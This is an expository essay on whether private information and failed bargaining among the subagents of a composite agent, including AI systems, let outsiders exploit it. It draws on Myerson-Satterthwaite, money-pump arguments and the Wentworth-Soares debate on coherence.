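# Whether Inefficient Internal Bargaining Makes a Composite Agent Exploitable from Outside

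## Composite agents, private information and money pumps

A composite agent is a system whose choices result from the interaction of parts that have their own goals. Committees and markets are examples. Some researchers describe the human mind this way, and some extend the description to AI. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) treats a neural network as a pool of smaller agents, similar to a person's separate desires to eat, sleep and play. Each part of a composite agent is called a subagent and is modeled as having its own preferences and information. An outsider is anyone else who trades, bets or contracts with the composite agent or its subagents.

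Economists have known since the early 1980s that bargainers who hide their preferences from one another will sometimes miss a deal that all of them would have welcomed. Philosophers and decision theorists have long argued that a trader can drain money from an agent whose preferences are inconsistent. Together, these ideas raise the question of whether an outsider can profit when the parts of a composite agent fail to make a deal, and whether that profit comes at anyone's expense.

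### Two subagents and one item

Suppose a composite agent has two subagents and one indivisible item. The subagent that owns the item values it at c, and the other, the buyer, values it at v. Each knows its own value, but knows only that the other's is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Both are risk-neutral and value money equally. This standard example comes from Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*.

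Suppose the two use a simple game that the economists Chatterjee and Samuelson had already studied. Both name a price simultaneously. If the buyer's price is higher, the buyer pays the average of the two prices and gets the item; otherwise the owner keeps it. Chatterjee and Samuelson found an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that are best replies to each other, in which the owner asks 2c/3 + 1/4 and the buyer bids 2v/3 + 1/12.

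Now let c be 0.5 and v be 0.7. A sale at any price between those two numbers would leave both subagents better off, with a total gain of 0.2. But the owner asks 0.583 and the buyer bids 0.55, so there is no sale.

Neither of them made a mistake. Given how the buyer bids, an honest ask of 0.5 would sell the item with probability 0.375 at an average price of about 0.56, for an expected gain of 0.023. An ask of 0.583 lowers the probability of a sale to 0.25, but it raises the average price to 0.625 and doubles the average profit per sale, so the expected gain is 0.031. The buyer has the same reason to bid low. As a result, they trade only when v exceeds c by at least 0.25, and here the gap between 0.7 and 0.5 is only 0.2.

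An outsider who somehow knew both valuations could buy the item for 0.55 and resell it for 0.65. The owner and the buyer would each be 0.05 better off than without the sale, and the outsider would keep 0.10. The outsider would be profiting from the subagents' failure to trade with each other, but it is hard to identify anyone who is harmed, and whether this counts as exploitation is disputed. An outsider who did not know the valuations would take more risk, and might be left with an item that the buyer won't take.

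### The rules of the bargain

One outcome Pareto-dominates another when it makes at least one subagent better off and none worse off. John Wentworth's essay *Why Subagents?* gives the example of a committee of two that changes its pizza order only by unanimous agreement. One member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms, and neither cares about the other's topping. They agree to add pepperoni to a plain pizza because it pleases the first member and makes no difference to the second. The first member blocks replacing the pepperoni with mushrooms because that would make them worse off. Lee and colleagues set a stricter test for their neural networks. They ask when pooling several agents, each a probability distribution over outcomes, leaves every agent better off by its own measure. They proved that this is impossible with two outcomes and possible with three or more.

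A missed gain is an available change that would have made every subagent better off but did not happen. In the standard example, with c at 0.5 and v at 0.7, a sale at 0.6 would give each side a gain of 0.1, which is missed if no sale happens. The pizza committee doesn't have this problem, because nothing in the example prevents its members from knowing each other's tastes. The owner and the buyer, however, have private information. A subagent's type is what it privately knows about itself, so the types here are c and v.

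A mechanism is the set of rules that turns the subagents' messages into an outcome and payments. The price-naming game is a mechanism, and so is any scheme in which the subagents just report their types to a coordinator. Myerson and Satterthwaite describe such a scheme with two functions: p(c, v), the probability that the item changes hands, and x(c, v), the expected payment from buyer to owner.

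A mechanism is incentive compatible when no subagent gains by misreporting its type, provided that the other reports honestly. The price-naming game fails this condition if the prices count as reports, since an owner with a value of 0.5 does better to say 0.583. But an honest mechanism can produce the same results. Both subagents report their true values privately to a coordinator, the item changes hands only if v is at least c + 1/4, and the price is (c + v + 0.5)/3. The owner gains nothing by exaggerating to the coordinator, because the formula already includes the most profitable amount of exaggeration. The same construction works for any equilibrium of any bargaining game, which economists call the revelation principle. Whatever holds for every incentive-compatible mechanism therefore holds for every way in which the two subagents could bargain.

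The last two conditions are voluntary participation and budget balance. Participation is voluntary when each subagent, knowing its own type, expects to do at least as well by taking part as by staying out. A rule that forced the owner to give up the item for 0.3 would violate this condition whenever c is above 0.3. Budget balance means that the owner receives exactly what the buyer pays. A sponsor could easily get the item sold by paying the owner 0.7 and charging the buyer 0.5, but would have to supply the missing 0.2.

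The first-best is the best outcome that could be reached if all types were known. In the standard example, this means a sale whenever v exceeds c. The second-best is the best outcome that can be reached when subagents need an incentive to reveal their types and to take part. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that the second-best falls short of the first-best when no money comes in from outside.

### Three moments at which to judge

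Ex ante means before anyone knows the types. At the interim stage each subagent knows only its own type, and ex post all types are known. An owner's gain from the same game can differ across these stages. In the price-naming game, the owner's expected gain is about 0.07 before learning c and 0.031 after learning that c is 0.5. Ex post, if the buyer's value is 0.7, that owner has gained nothing and the pair have missed a joint gain of 0.2.

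The moment also affects which mechanism performs better. In his Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, Myerson (2007) gives an example in which an object is worth either $0 or $80 to a seller and either $100 or $20 to a buyer, with each value equally likely. He calls the $0 seller and the $100 buyer "weak" because they would accept more prices, and the other two types "strong". If a mediator split the difference between the traders' reported values, a weak seller would expect $30 from reporting honestly and $45 from claiming to be strong.

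Myerson's repaired plans remove the temptation by making a deal less likely whenever one trader claims to be strong. In the first plan, a weak and a strong trader reach a deal with probability 5/6, at a price that gives the strong one no profit. In the second, they reach a deal with probability 1/2, at a price that gives the strong one the whole $20 surplus. In both, two weak traders always deal at $50. Ex ante, each trader expects $16.67 under the first plan and $15 under the second. But a trader who knows that it is strong will prefer the second plan, because it expects $5 under that plan and nothing under the first. Ex post, the first plan leaves a worthwhile trade undone with probability 1/12, and the second with probability 1/4.

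Holmstrom and Myerson (1983), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, compared six concepts of efficiency, which differ in when welfare is judged and whether incentive constraints are taken into account. When the owner and the buyer walk away from a gain of 0.2, the outcome is inefficient ex post, but another rule would not necessarily have served them better ex ante.

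### The classic money pump

A money pump takes something away from an agent, whereas a missed gain leaves the subagents where they were. The oldest example of a money pump involves a single person. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955) present it in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, and credit Norman Dalkey of the Rand Corporation with the inspiration. Mr. S. has a choice of three jobs: full professor at $5,000, associate professor at $5,500 and assistant professor at $6,000. He prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, because each difference in rank matters more to him than $500. But he prefers assistant to full, because the $1,000 difference in salary outweighs the difference in rank.

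The department head notices this and charges Mr. S. $25 to exchange the assistant professorship for the associate one, then another $25 to move up to full professor. He then points out that Mr. S. would rather be an assistant professor, and says he could arrange that too. A third payment of $25 would return Mr. S. to the job where he started, $75 poorer, and the same trades could then be repeated.

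A money pump is a series of trades that an agent accepts one by one and that is certain to leave it worse off than when it started. A gamble that turns out badly is not a money pump, because the loss was not certain in advance.

Mr. S. can avoid the money pump if he knows all the offers in advance and reasons backwards from the last one. He will then stop after the first swap, with a job he likes better than the one he began with. Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) accepts this and rearranges the offers so that foresight no longer helps. Suppose the victim is a full professor and the dean announces three successive offers, with the sequence ending as soon as the victim accepts one. The first is to pay a small fee and remain a full professor. The second is to become an associate professor, and the third is to become an assistant professor. A victim who refuses all three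 remains a full professor without paying the fee.

He would accept the third offer, since he prefers the assistant professorship to the full professorship. The second offer is therefore a choice between associate and assistant, and he would take associate. The first offer is then a choice between the full professorship less a fee and the associate professorship. If the fee is small enough, he pays it, even though he already had the full professorship.

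For money-pump arguments, Gustafsson requires that the exploiter not rely on knowledge the victim lacks, because losing to someone who knows more is not necessarily a sign of irrationality. This condition matters for composite agents because the outsider who bought at 0.55 and sold at 0.65 knew both types, which neither subagent did.

### What a coherence argument claims

A coherence argument claims that an agent which avoids exploitation must act as if it were maximising expected utility, that is, as if it gave every outcome a number and chose the option with the highest probability-weighted average. Levine's *Math for AI Safety* (2026) gives a short statement of the case, based on von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem about preferences over lotteries. If the agent can compare any two lotteries, has no preference cycles, does not reverse its preferences abruptly when probabilities change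 slightly, and keeps its preference between two lotteries when both are mixed in the same proportion with a third, then some utility function represents its choices. The theorem does not cover trade or loss, so the argument also uses a money pump, in which an agent with cyclic preferences pays to trade around the cycle and ends up poorer. Competition may therefore, over time, select for agents that look like maximisers. Harris's *Summary*, a digest of a paper by the philosopher Adam Bales, sets out the version about AI as three claims: that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and that we can predict the behaviour of agents that do so. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) warns that the argument is weaker than the alignment literature has often presumed.

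Composite agents pose a problem for Harris's second claim. The owner and the buyer each maximise expected utility, and neither has cyclic preferences, yet together they missed out on gains worth 0.2. If an outsider could use that failure to make them worse off than before, any composite agent whose parts have private information would be under pressure to become a single maximiser or lose its resources. If an outsider can profit only by making them better off, that particular pressure disappears, and a composite agent might stay inefficient for a long time without losing its resources to outsiders.

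### The order of the checks

We first need a standard for exploitation, because the outsider's 0.10 looks like a fee if we compare the subagents with how they stood before, and like a loss if we compare them with the deal they could have made on their own. We also need to know how much loss private information makes unavoidable, or we might blame the subagents for missing gains that no mechanism could have secured. We can then look at the composite agent's choices from outside, as the department head looked at Mr. S., and search for a series of accepted trades that ends in a guaranteed loss.

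Even if the search finds no pump, an outsider may be able to profit as a go-between. So the next step is to calculate how much an outsider can earn if they know only the range that c and v come from. After that, one can relax the assumptions in the outsider's favour by letting them learn the types, offer other contracts, or deal with one subagent without the other's knowledge.

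## Decide what would count as exploitation

The outsider bought the item from the owner for 0.55 and resold it to the buyer for 0.65. We could use at least three standards for a composite agent to decide whether this trade exploited the owner and the buyer.

An agent meets the sure-loss standard, the weakest of the three, if nobody can money-pump it and so leave it worse off for certain. For a composite agent, "worse off" can mean that at least one subagent has lost and none has gained. The full-information standard is much stricter and requires that the agent never miss a gain that someone who knew every subagent's type could point out. The attainable-gain standard lies in between. Under it, a missed gain counts against the agent only if the subagents could have secured it, given what each knew and had reason to reveal.

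If the owner values the item at 0.5 and the buyer values it at 0.7, but they fail to trade, they still meet the sure-loss standard, since the owner keeps the item and the buyer keeps the money. They fail the full-information standard by 0.2. They meet the attainable-gain standard because Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no incentive-compatible, voluntary and budget-balanced mechanism gives this pair a larger total expected gain than the price-naming game in the equilibrium described earlier. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), a survey published with that year's Nobel prize in economics, cites their paper for the efficiency of such double auctions once incentives are taken into account.

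An agent can also avoid sure losses and fail both of the other standards. In an example of Myerson's, a seller values an item at $0 (weak) or $80 (strong), and a buyer values it at $100 (weak) or $20 (strong). When the plan is to split the difference between reported values, there is an equilibrium in which each weak trader claims to be strong 60% of the time. Nobody trades at a loss, but the pair miss a worthwhile trade with probability 0.39. A weak trader expects to gain $18 and a strong one $2. Under another of Myerson's plans, a weak trader and a strong one make a deal with probability 5/8, at a price that gives the strong one a $10 profit. Honest reporting is an equilibrium under this plan, and a weak trader expects to gain $28.13 and a strong one $3.13. Both traders would gain from switching to the second plan whatever their types, so they could agree to switch without revealing anything.

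### The argument between Wentworth and Soares

John Wentworth debated these standards in public with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, and continued the next morning with Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Soares later condensed both conversations into a dialogue and invented the examples for Wentworth's side. Wentworth said the dialogue did not misrepresent his views in any important way.

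Wentworth began with a gap in the coherence arguments. A system that nobody can pump for resources may still lack a utility function. To have one, it must also never pass up a guaranteed gain. Suppose a system refuses to trade one mushroom for one pepper, and also refuses to trade one pepper for two mushrooms. It has lost nothing, but accepting both trades would have left it with an extra mushroom.

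His first example was a market with two traders. Alice ranks her holdings of p peppers and m mushrooms by p²m, and Bob ranks his by pm². At a market price of three peppers per mushroom, Alice stops trading when she has six peppers for every mushroom, and Bob when he has one and a half. (Soares swaps these ratios. With the ratios corrected, both traders would refuse the offer he used, so this example uses a different one.) Someone then offers the market 60,000 peppers for 10,000 mushrooms. If Alice owns nearly everything, with 120,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms, the decision is hers. The trade multiplies p²m by 1.125, so she accepts. If Bob owns nearly everything, with 30,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms, the trade multiplies pm² by 0.75, so he refuses. The market price is the same in both cases, so the market's response depends on who holds the wealth.

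Soares replied that nobody had claimed that every unexploitable system is an optimiser, only that a sufficiently good optimiser is unexploitable. He conceded that he had sometimes blurred the difference between not losing money and not passing up free money, but he expected highly capable AI systems to avoid both losing money and passing it up. Wentworth saw an obvious competitive reason for systems to avoid being money-pumped, but no equally compelling reason for them to avoid choices that depend on their history. Soares thought the reason to avoid such choices was the gains they miss.

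Soares also suggested that the market might have consistent preferences about who gets what, even if it had none about total quantities. Wentworth answered with two offers: "Alice loses 1 pepper, Bob gains 2 mushrooms" and "Alice gains 3 peppers, Bob loses 2 mushrooms". Alice vetoes the first and Bob vetoes the second, even though the two together would have given Alice two more peppers and left Bob where he started.

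Soares flatly denied that capable agents would refuse. He said they would accept both offers, Alice would give Bob a pepper, and each would end up one pepper richer. Wentworth objected that the agents had no obvious way to choose among the possible bargains. They cannot just pick the bargain with the highest total utility, because doubling all of Alice's utilities could change which bargain that is without changing her choices. Soares agreed that utility functions alone do not determine the split. He said the agents also need to know what each of them considers fair, perhaps a point halfway between each one's best and worst deals.

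Wentworth then pointed out that this assumes a side channel through which Alice can pay Bob. Soares thought agents would fight to establish one and could sometimes do without it. Suppose Alice and Bob know that the market will receive one of two equally likely offers. In one, Alice gains $1,000,000 and Bob loses $1, and in the other, Bob gains $1,000,000 and Alice loses $1. If they agree beforehand to accept whichever offer comes, each expects to gain $499,999.50.

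Wentworth called this something of an update but maintained that the world is full of systems that make no such arrangements, including bacteria, organs and today's financial markets. Soares accepted that as a description of existing systems. *Why Not Subagents?*, which Wentworth wrote with David Lorell in 2023, retracts the argument of his earlier essay and credits Soares with changing his mind. It argues that subagents have an incentive to sign contracts, before any offers arrive, about which trades each will stop vetoing. By randomising some of those commitments, they can all gain in expectation, and the group ends up acting like a single utility maximiser.

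### What the side payment requires

Alice has to be confident that the second offer will come, because if it doesn't, she has given up a pepper for nothing. Bob has to be confident that Alice will compensate him afterwards. *Why Not Subagents?* acknowledges that if they disagree about which offers are likely, there may be no contract that appeals to both, but it suggests that bets or insurance might help.

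But they need to know very little about each other's tastes. Bob gains two mushrooms and loses two, which leaves two extra peppers. If both of them like peppers, getting one each makes both better off, whatever their types. Bob might hold out for a larger share, but he can't plausibly claim that a free pepper is worse than nothing.

Suppose instead that the two offers together would leave Alice with one more onion and Bob with one fewer mushroom, and that Alice can compensate Bob in peppers. The onion is worth v peppers to Alice and the mushroom is worth c peppers to Bob. If v and c are private and uniform between 0 and 1, this is the standard example again. A payment of 0.6 peppers works when v is 0.7 and c is 0.5, but Alice would refuse to pay it if v were 0.4, and Bob would refuse to accept it if c were 0.8. No fixed payment works for every v and c, so they have to learn each other's values,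 which gives Alice a reason to understate v and Bob a reason to overstate c. If they use the price-naming game, they will turn down both offers when v is 0.7 and c is 0.5.

So Soares's solution is as easy as it looks only if Alice and Bob know of a particular division that every possible type would accept, not just that a gain exists. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes an extreme case, due to the economists George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite, in which a group must agree unanimously to fund a public project. As the group grows, the probability that it funds the project falls to zero, even though everyone knows they would be jointly better off with it. Each member can still claim the project is worth less to them than their share of the cost.

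Alice and Bob could avoid the problem by signing a contract before they learn their own types. The million-dollar agreement works this way, because neither knows which of them the offer will favour. *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules* (Crawford, 1985) studies how the limits of contracting depend on this timing. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes a mechanism by Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet (1979) that is fully efficient and balances the budget, but which some participants would refuse to join once they knew their types.

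In the standard example, their method produces a contract in which the buyer gets the item whenever v exceeds c, and pays the owner 1/4 + (v² − c²)/2 whether or not the item changes hands. A buyer who reports r gets the item with probability r and pays r²/2 more than one who reports zero. Its expected gain over reporting zero is therefore vr − r²/2, which is highest when r equals v, so the buyer does best by reporting truthfully. A similar calculation holds for the owner. Before learning its type, each side expects to gain about 0.083, compared with 0.07 in the price-naming game. But a buyer who learns that v is only 0.2 expects to lose 0.063, and an owner who learns that c is 0.9 expects to lose 0.078. Both would leave if they could, so the contract has to bind the subagents after they learn their types. A subagent that has always known its own tastes never had a chance to sign it beforehand.

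### Efficiency when incentives count

Holmstrom and Myerson make the attainable-gain standard precise. A mechanism is feasible if it is incentive compatible and meets any other applicable conditions, which here are voluntary participation and budget balance. U(i, d) is what subagent i expects to gain from mechanism d before it knows its type, and U(i, d | t) is what it expects to gain once it knows its type is t.

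A feasible mechanism d is ex ante incentive efficient if no other feasible mechanism d′ makes U(i, d′) at least as large as U(i, d) for every subagent i, and larger for at least one. It is interim incentive efficient if no feasible d′ makes U(i, d′ | t) at least as large as U(i, d | t) for every type t of every subagent i, and larger for at least one type. It is ex post incentive efficient if no feasible d′ leaves every subagent at least as well off under every combination of types, and at least one subagent better off under at least one combination.

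The ex ante test is the hardest to pass. If an alternative mechanism were better for some types and worse for none, it would also be better on average, so any mechanism that passes the ex ante test also passes the interim test. But a mechanism can pass the interim test and fail the ex ante test. Myerson's plan in which a weak and a strong trader deal with probability 1/2 is interim efficient, but the plan in which they deal with probability 5/6 gives both traders more ex ante.

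Čopič (2017) writes in *Robust Efficient Decision Rules* that Holmstrom and Myerson discarded the ex post version because they took all information to be public at the ex post stage. No incentive problem would then remain, and ordinary Pareto efficiency would be the right test. Čopič disagrees, arguing that a mechanism that no equilibrium could produce is not a real alternative to one that works, even if its outcomes would be better.

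This disagreement comes from the difference between an outcome and the mechanism that produced it. Under the 5/6 plan, a weak seller and a strong buyer sometimes fail to make a trade worth $20 to them. That outcome is Pareto-dominated, since a sale at $10 would have left each of them $10 better off. But changing the plan so that they always trade would give weak traders a reason to lie. The plan sets the price at $20 when only the seller is weak and at $80 when only the buyer is weak. If these trades always went ahead, a weak seller would expect $35 from honesty, which is half of $20 plus half of $50. By claiming to be strong, it would sell to a weak buyer at $80 half the time and expect $40. Weak sellers and weak buyers would both lie, and the plan would no longer work as designed. At a probability of 5/6, honesty and lying are both worth $33.33. The occasional failed trade keeps weak traders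 honest, so removing it in one case changes what they report in all the others.

The subagents must also stick to the plan after a trade has failed. If they expect to reopen negotiations and trade anyway, a weak trader can again profit from claiming to be strong. An outsider who reliably completed failed trades could have the same effect.

They may also want to abandon the plan before using it. Holmstrom and Myerson give an example in which everyone may vote to reject an incentive-efficient rule. Myerson's two plans suggest how this could happen. Strong traders prefer the 1/2 plan, so if both are strong, both might vote to switch to it. But a strong trader profits from that plan only if it meets a weak partner, and a vote to switch is evidence that the voter is strong. If the traders take this into account, they no longer have a reason to switch. Holmstrom and Myerson call a rule durable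 if it can resist unanimous rejection of this kind, and they show that efficient durable rules exist.

### Is a missed gain irrational?

Soares argues that agents who value resources will look for a way to get them. He recommends asking whether the participants in a market could somehow end up richer if they were all as smart as you and strongly motivated. If they could, he thinks it is a mistake to predict that they won't. This argument is persuasive for the peppers, and for Myerson's traders who bluff 60% of the time, because in both cases there is an improvement that every type would accept.

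It is less persuasive for the owner and the buyer. Even if both were very intelligent and knew the theory perfectly, the owner would still have reason to ask for more than its true price, and the buyer to offer less. *Why Not Subagents?* allows an exception to its argument when bargaining breaks down. With private information, even the best available mechanism can involve some breakdowns.

Myerson also shows that the same people can miss gains or capture all of them depending on who owns the object at the start. Suppose the trader who values it at $20 or $100 is now the owner, and the trader who values it at $0 or $80 is the buyer. A fixed price of $50 always leaves the object with whoever values it more, because the owner sells only if it is worth $20 to them and the buyer buys only if it is worth $80. The traders are no more rational than they were under the original ownership. The economist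 Ronald Coase had argued that without transaction costs, free trade leads to efficiency regardless of initial ownership, and Myerson treats the need to motivate honesty as one source of those costs.

I would therefore call a missed gain irrational only when it fails the attainable-gain standard. Other missed gains can still be harmful. French villages were much slower than English ones to enclose open fields and drain marshland, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences suggests this was arguably because French villages required unanimity. This difference may partly explain why English agricultural productivity grew faster between 1600 and 1800. The French villagers could have lost a great deal this way without anyone using them as a money pump.

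### Fees and losses

*Why Not Subagents?* points out that a third party could take a share of the gains for arranging a contract between subagents. It asks economists who believe that real markets leave such gains unclaimed, "why aren't you rich yet?" Suppose a broker persuades Alice and Bob to accept both of Wentworth's offers and keeps half a pepper, leaving one and a half peppers, enough to give each of them 0.75. The broker profits from their failure to coordinate, but both are better off than they would have been without the broker.

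Suppose the transactions repeat. Mr. S. loses $75 each time he cycles through his three jobs, so he will eventually run out of money, while Alice and Bob gain 0.75 peppers each time. They would gain more without the broker, and a rival pair that could coordinate for free would grow richer faster. That could matter if the pairs were competing for something scarce, but the broker's fee would never reduce what Alice and Bob already had.

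Some cases are harder to classify. Suppose the owner's value c is 0.3 and the buyer's value v is 0.7. In the price-naming game the owner asks 0.45, the buyer bids 0.55, and they trade at 0.50 for a gain of 0.2 each. Now suppose an outsider who knows both values buys the item for 0.45 before they bargain and sells it for 0.55. The owner and the buyer each gain 0.15, which is 0.05 less than they would have gained without the outsider. Yet if they inferred nothing from the offers, both had good reason to accept, because each knew only its own value and expected to gain about 0.10 from bargaining, while the outsider offered a certain 0.15. At the interim stage the outsider was insuring them against a failed negotiation, but ex post it took part of a gain they would have had anyway. It still isn't a money pump, because both finished better off than they started.

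## Measure the loss that private information makes unavoidable

Applying the attainable-gain standard requires knowing how large a gain was attainable. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem can be used to calculate the part of the shortfall from the first-best that no mechanism could have avoided.

### The theorem and its conditions

Myerson and Satterthwaite consider one owner, one buyer and one indivisible item, and make these assumptions:

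- The owner's value c lies in one interval and the buyer's value v in another, and the two intervals overlap in more than a single point.
- Every value within each interval is possible (formally, each value has a continuous and positive probability density).
- The values c and v are independent.
- Each subagent knows its own value but only the probability distribution of the other's.
- Both are risk-neutral, and each simply adds the item's value to its money.
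- Each can refuse to take part after learning its own value.
- No money comes in from outside.

Under these conditions, no equilibrium of any bargaining game transfers the item whenever v exceeds c and leaves it with the owner otherwise. According to lecture notes from Ohio State University, the result also implicitly assumes that neither side can credibly prove its value to the other.

The theorem is stronger than it may look, because two of its conditions are lenient. A subagent may end up losing money, as long as it did not expect to when it agreed to take part. The payments need to balance only on average, since risk-neutral subagents can absorb the fluctuations. *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere, 2000) extends the result to negotiations that take time, where delaying a sale reduces its value and so has the same effect as making it less likely.

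### Why honesty costs more than the trade is worth

Suppose a mechanism sold the item whenever v exceeds c in the standard example. An owner with a value of 0.6 would sell with probability 0.4, the chance that v is above 0.6. An owner with a value of 0.5 could claim a value of 0.6. It would then receive the same payments and sell just as often, but it would give up an item worth 0.1 less to it, so it would expect to gain 0.04 more than the 0.6 owner. To remove the incentive to lie, the mechanism must let the 0.5 owner expect to gain at least 0.04 more than the 0.6 owner when both report truthfully.

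Repeating this comparison in ever smaller steps gives the exact amount. An owner with value t sells with probability 1 − t, so each tiny reduction in the owner's value raises its expected gain by 1 − t times the reduction. An owner with value 1 never sells, and its expected gain is at least zero because it would refuse to take part if it expected a loss. Adding up the steps from 1 down to c shows that an owner with value c must expect to gain at least (1 − c)²/2, which is 0.125 when c is 0.5. Economists call this gain an information rent, and the subagent receives it because it could have pretended to be less eager to sell.

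By the same reasoning, a buyer with value v must expect to gain at least v²/2. Averaged over all types, each side's rent is 1/6, for a total of 1/3. But efficient trade creates an average gain of only 1/6, because v exceeds c only half the time, and by 1/3 on average when it does. The rents needed to keep both sides honest would therefore be twice the gain available to share.

Changing the payment scheme can't avoid this, because the calculation depends only on how often each type trades. For other distributions, let F(t) be the probability that the owner's value is below t and G(t) the probability that the buyer's is. The shortfall is the integral of F(t)(1 − G(t)) over the range where the two intervals overlap, and it is positive whenever the intervals overlap. In the standard example, this is the integral of t(1 − t) from 0 to 1, which is again 1/6.

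Ausubel and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a different argument. Suppose that whenever v exceeds c, the buyer pays c and the owner receives v. The buyer's report then affects whether it buys but not what it pays, so a lie could only make it overpay or miss a bargain. The owner has no reason to lie either. But each side has to receive the whole gain from the sale. With v at 0.7 and c at 0.5, each gains 0.2 from a sale that creates only 0.2, so the buyer's payment falls 0.2 short of what the owner receives.

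A sponsor would have to make up the difference at every sale, at an average cost of 1/6. It couldn't recover the money by charging the subagents an entry fee. An owner with a value of 1 and a buyer with a value of 0 expect to gain nothing, so they would refuse to pay any fee, and the sponsor can't tell which types it is facing. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that 1/6 is the smallest average subsidy that would make fully efficient trade possible here.

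### The most the two can gain

Without a sponsor, the owner and the buyer have to give up some worthwhile sales, and the best mechanism gives up those with the smallest gains. Allowing a sale at particular values of c and v creates a gain of v − c, but it also raises the rents of every more eager type that might imitate the owner or the buyer. These types are the owners with values below c, who are a fraction c of all owners, and the buyers with values above v, who are a fraction 1 − v of all buyers. After these rents, the sale contributes (v − c) − c − (1 − v), or 2(v − c) − 1, to the mechanism's budget.

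A sale therefore pays for itself only if v exceeds c by at least 1/2. Sales with smaller gaps run a deficit, which the surplus from sales with larger gaps can cover. Because both the gain and the budget contribution depend only on the gap between v and c, the best plan is to include the sales with the largest gaps first and continue until the surplus is used up. Sales with gaps above 1/2 produce an average surplus of 1/24, and sales with gaps between 1/4 and 1/2 use up exactly that amount. The second-best rule is therefore to sell the item only when v exceeds c by at least 1/4.

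Under this rule, the item changes hands with probability 9/32, compared with 1/2 in the first-best outcome. The average gap when the item changes hands is 1/2, so the expected gain is 9/64, or about 0.141. That is 27/32, or roughly 84%, of the first-best gain of 1/6. The unavoidable loss is the remaining 5/192, or about 0.026.

The subagents miss a worthwhile trade with probability 7/32, but the average loss when they do is small, about 0.12.

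To make these sales happen, a sponsor would have to spend 1/6 on average to create additional gains of 5/192, or $6.40 for every extra dollar of gain. The subagents would receive this money as rents, and the sponsor could never get it back. Even the most valuable missed sales, those with a gap just under 1/4, would each add about 1/2 to the deficit.

### How the double auction reaches the second-best

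Chatterjee and Samuelson analysed the price-naming game, also called a double auction, with one bidder on each side in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (1983). Economists call the equilibrium described earlier the linear equilibrium because each price is a straight-line function of the subagent's value.

To check the owner's strategy, suppose the buyer bids its equilibrium amount, 2v/3 + 1/12. The bids are then spread evenly between 1/12 and 3/4. An owner who asks a price a in that range sells with probability 3(3/4 − a)/2. The sale price is halfway between the ask and the bid, so it averages (3a + 3/4)/4. The owner's expected gain is the probability of a sale multiplied by the difference between the average price and c. This gain is highest when a equals 2c/3 + 1/4, the owner's equilibrium ask. A mirror-image calculation confirms the buyer's strategy.

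The bid is at least as high as the ask exactly when v exceeds c by 1/4 or more, so this game produces the same sales as the second-best rule. It also gives away no unnecessary rents, because an owner with a value of 1 and a buyer with a value of 0 never trade and gain nothing. The subagents still exaggerate, and Ausubel and colleagues note that they do so more when a sale is more likely. For example, an owner with a value of 0 asks for 0.25, while an owner with a value of 0.75 asks for 0.75.

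Once both prices are named, each side can work out the other's value. After an ask of 0.583 and a bid of 0.55, for example, both can infer that they are giving up a gain of 0.2. Ausubel and colleagues calculate that, with probability 7/32, the subagents have to give up a gain they both know about. With probability 7/16, at least one of them knows before naming a price that no sale can happen, because c is above 3/4 or v is below 1/4. That subagent has a reason to propose a different game.

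Pratt and Zeckhauser (1992), in *Multidimensional Bargains and the Desirability of Ex Post Inefficiency*, found the same tension when people divide several goods. In their example, A and B divide food and athletic supplies, and only A knows how much A wants them. A would always claim to want both intensely. To discourage lying, the best incentive-compatible plan responds to that claim with a mix of goods that an honest claimant dislikes less than a dishonest one would. The mix is inefficient, so after an honest claim both A and B would like to renegotiate. As with Myerson's weak and strong traders, the plan works only if they commit not to. A composite agent whose subagents cannot commit this way may lose more than 5/192.

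### Poor rules and poor equilibria

Even under a good rule, the subagents may settle on a bad equilibrium. In a double auction, if the owner always asks 1 and the buyer always bids 0, neither can gain by changing its price, and they never trade. Leininger, Linhart and Radner, in *The Sealed-Bid Mechanism for Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (1987), showed that in the standard example the double auction has a very large set of equilibria that "range from second-best to worthless". They considered this a strong indictment of the theory, because the theory then gives no basis for recommending the game in practice.

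People seem to do better than this worst case. *The Sealed Bid Mechanism*, a report on eight experiments with the game, found that participants captured much of the available gains and behaved broadly as they would in the linear equilibrium. This is some reason to expect people to avoid the worthless equilibria, but other kinds of subagents may behave differently.

Some of the other equilibria amount to a fixed price. Suppose a bid equal to the ask results in a sale. An owner who values the item at 0.5 or less asks 0.5, and any other owner asks 1. A buyer who values it at 0.5 or more bids 0.5, and any other buyer bids 0. Neither can do better by changing strategy alone, and the item sells at 0.5 or not at all.

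At a fixed price p, the owner agrees with probability p and the buyer with probability 1 − p. When both agree, v exceeds c by 1/2 on average. The expected gain is therefore p(1 − p)/2, which reaches its maximum of 1/8 at p = 0.5. *Fixed-Price Approximations to Optimal Efficiency in Bilateral Trade* (Kang and Vondrák, 2019) proves that whenever the two values come from the same distribution, the best fixed price is the mean, which secures at least half of the first-best gain.

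A fixed price of 0.5 does worse than the linear equilibrium because it allows some sales with small gains while preventing others with large gains. The buyer and seller trade when v is 0.51 and c is 0.49, for a gain of only 0.02, but not when v is 0.45 and c is 0.05, when trading would gain 0.4.

Another simple rule lets one subagent name a take-it-or-leave-it price. An owner with value c would ask (1 + c)/2, and the expected gain would again be 1/8. The owner would get two-thirds of that, about 0.083, which is more than the 0.07 it expects from the linear equilibrium. An owner with the power to set the price might therefore keep this rule even though it is worse for the pair. *Robustness in Mechanism Design* (Hartline, 2026) reviews results for a version that chooses at random who names the price. This version achieves at least half of the second-best gain whatever the distributions, and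 later work showed that it also achieves at least 37% of the first-best gain.

The table separates the loss that the theorem makes unavoidable from the further loss due to the rule or the equilibrium.

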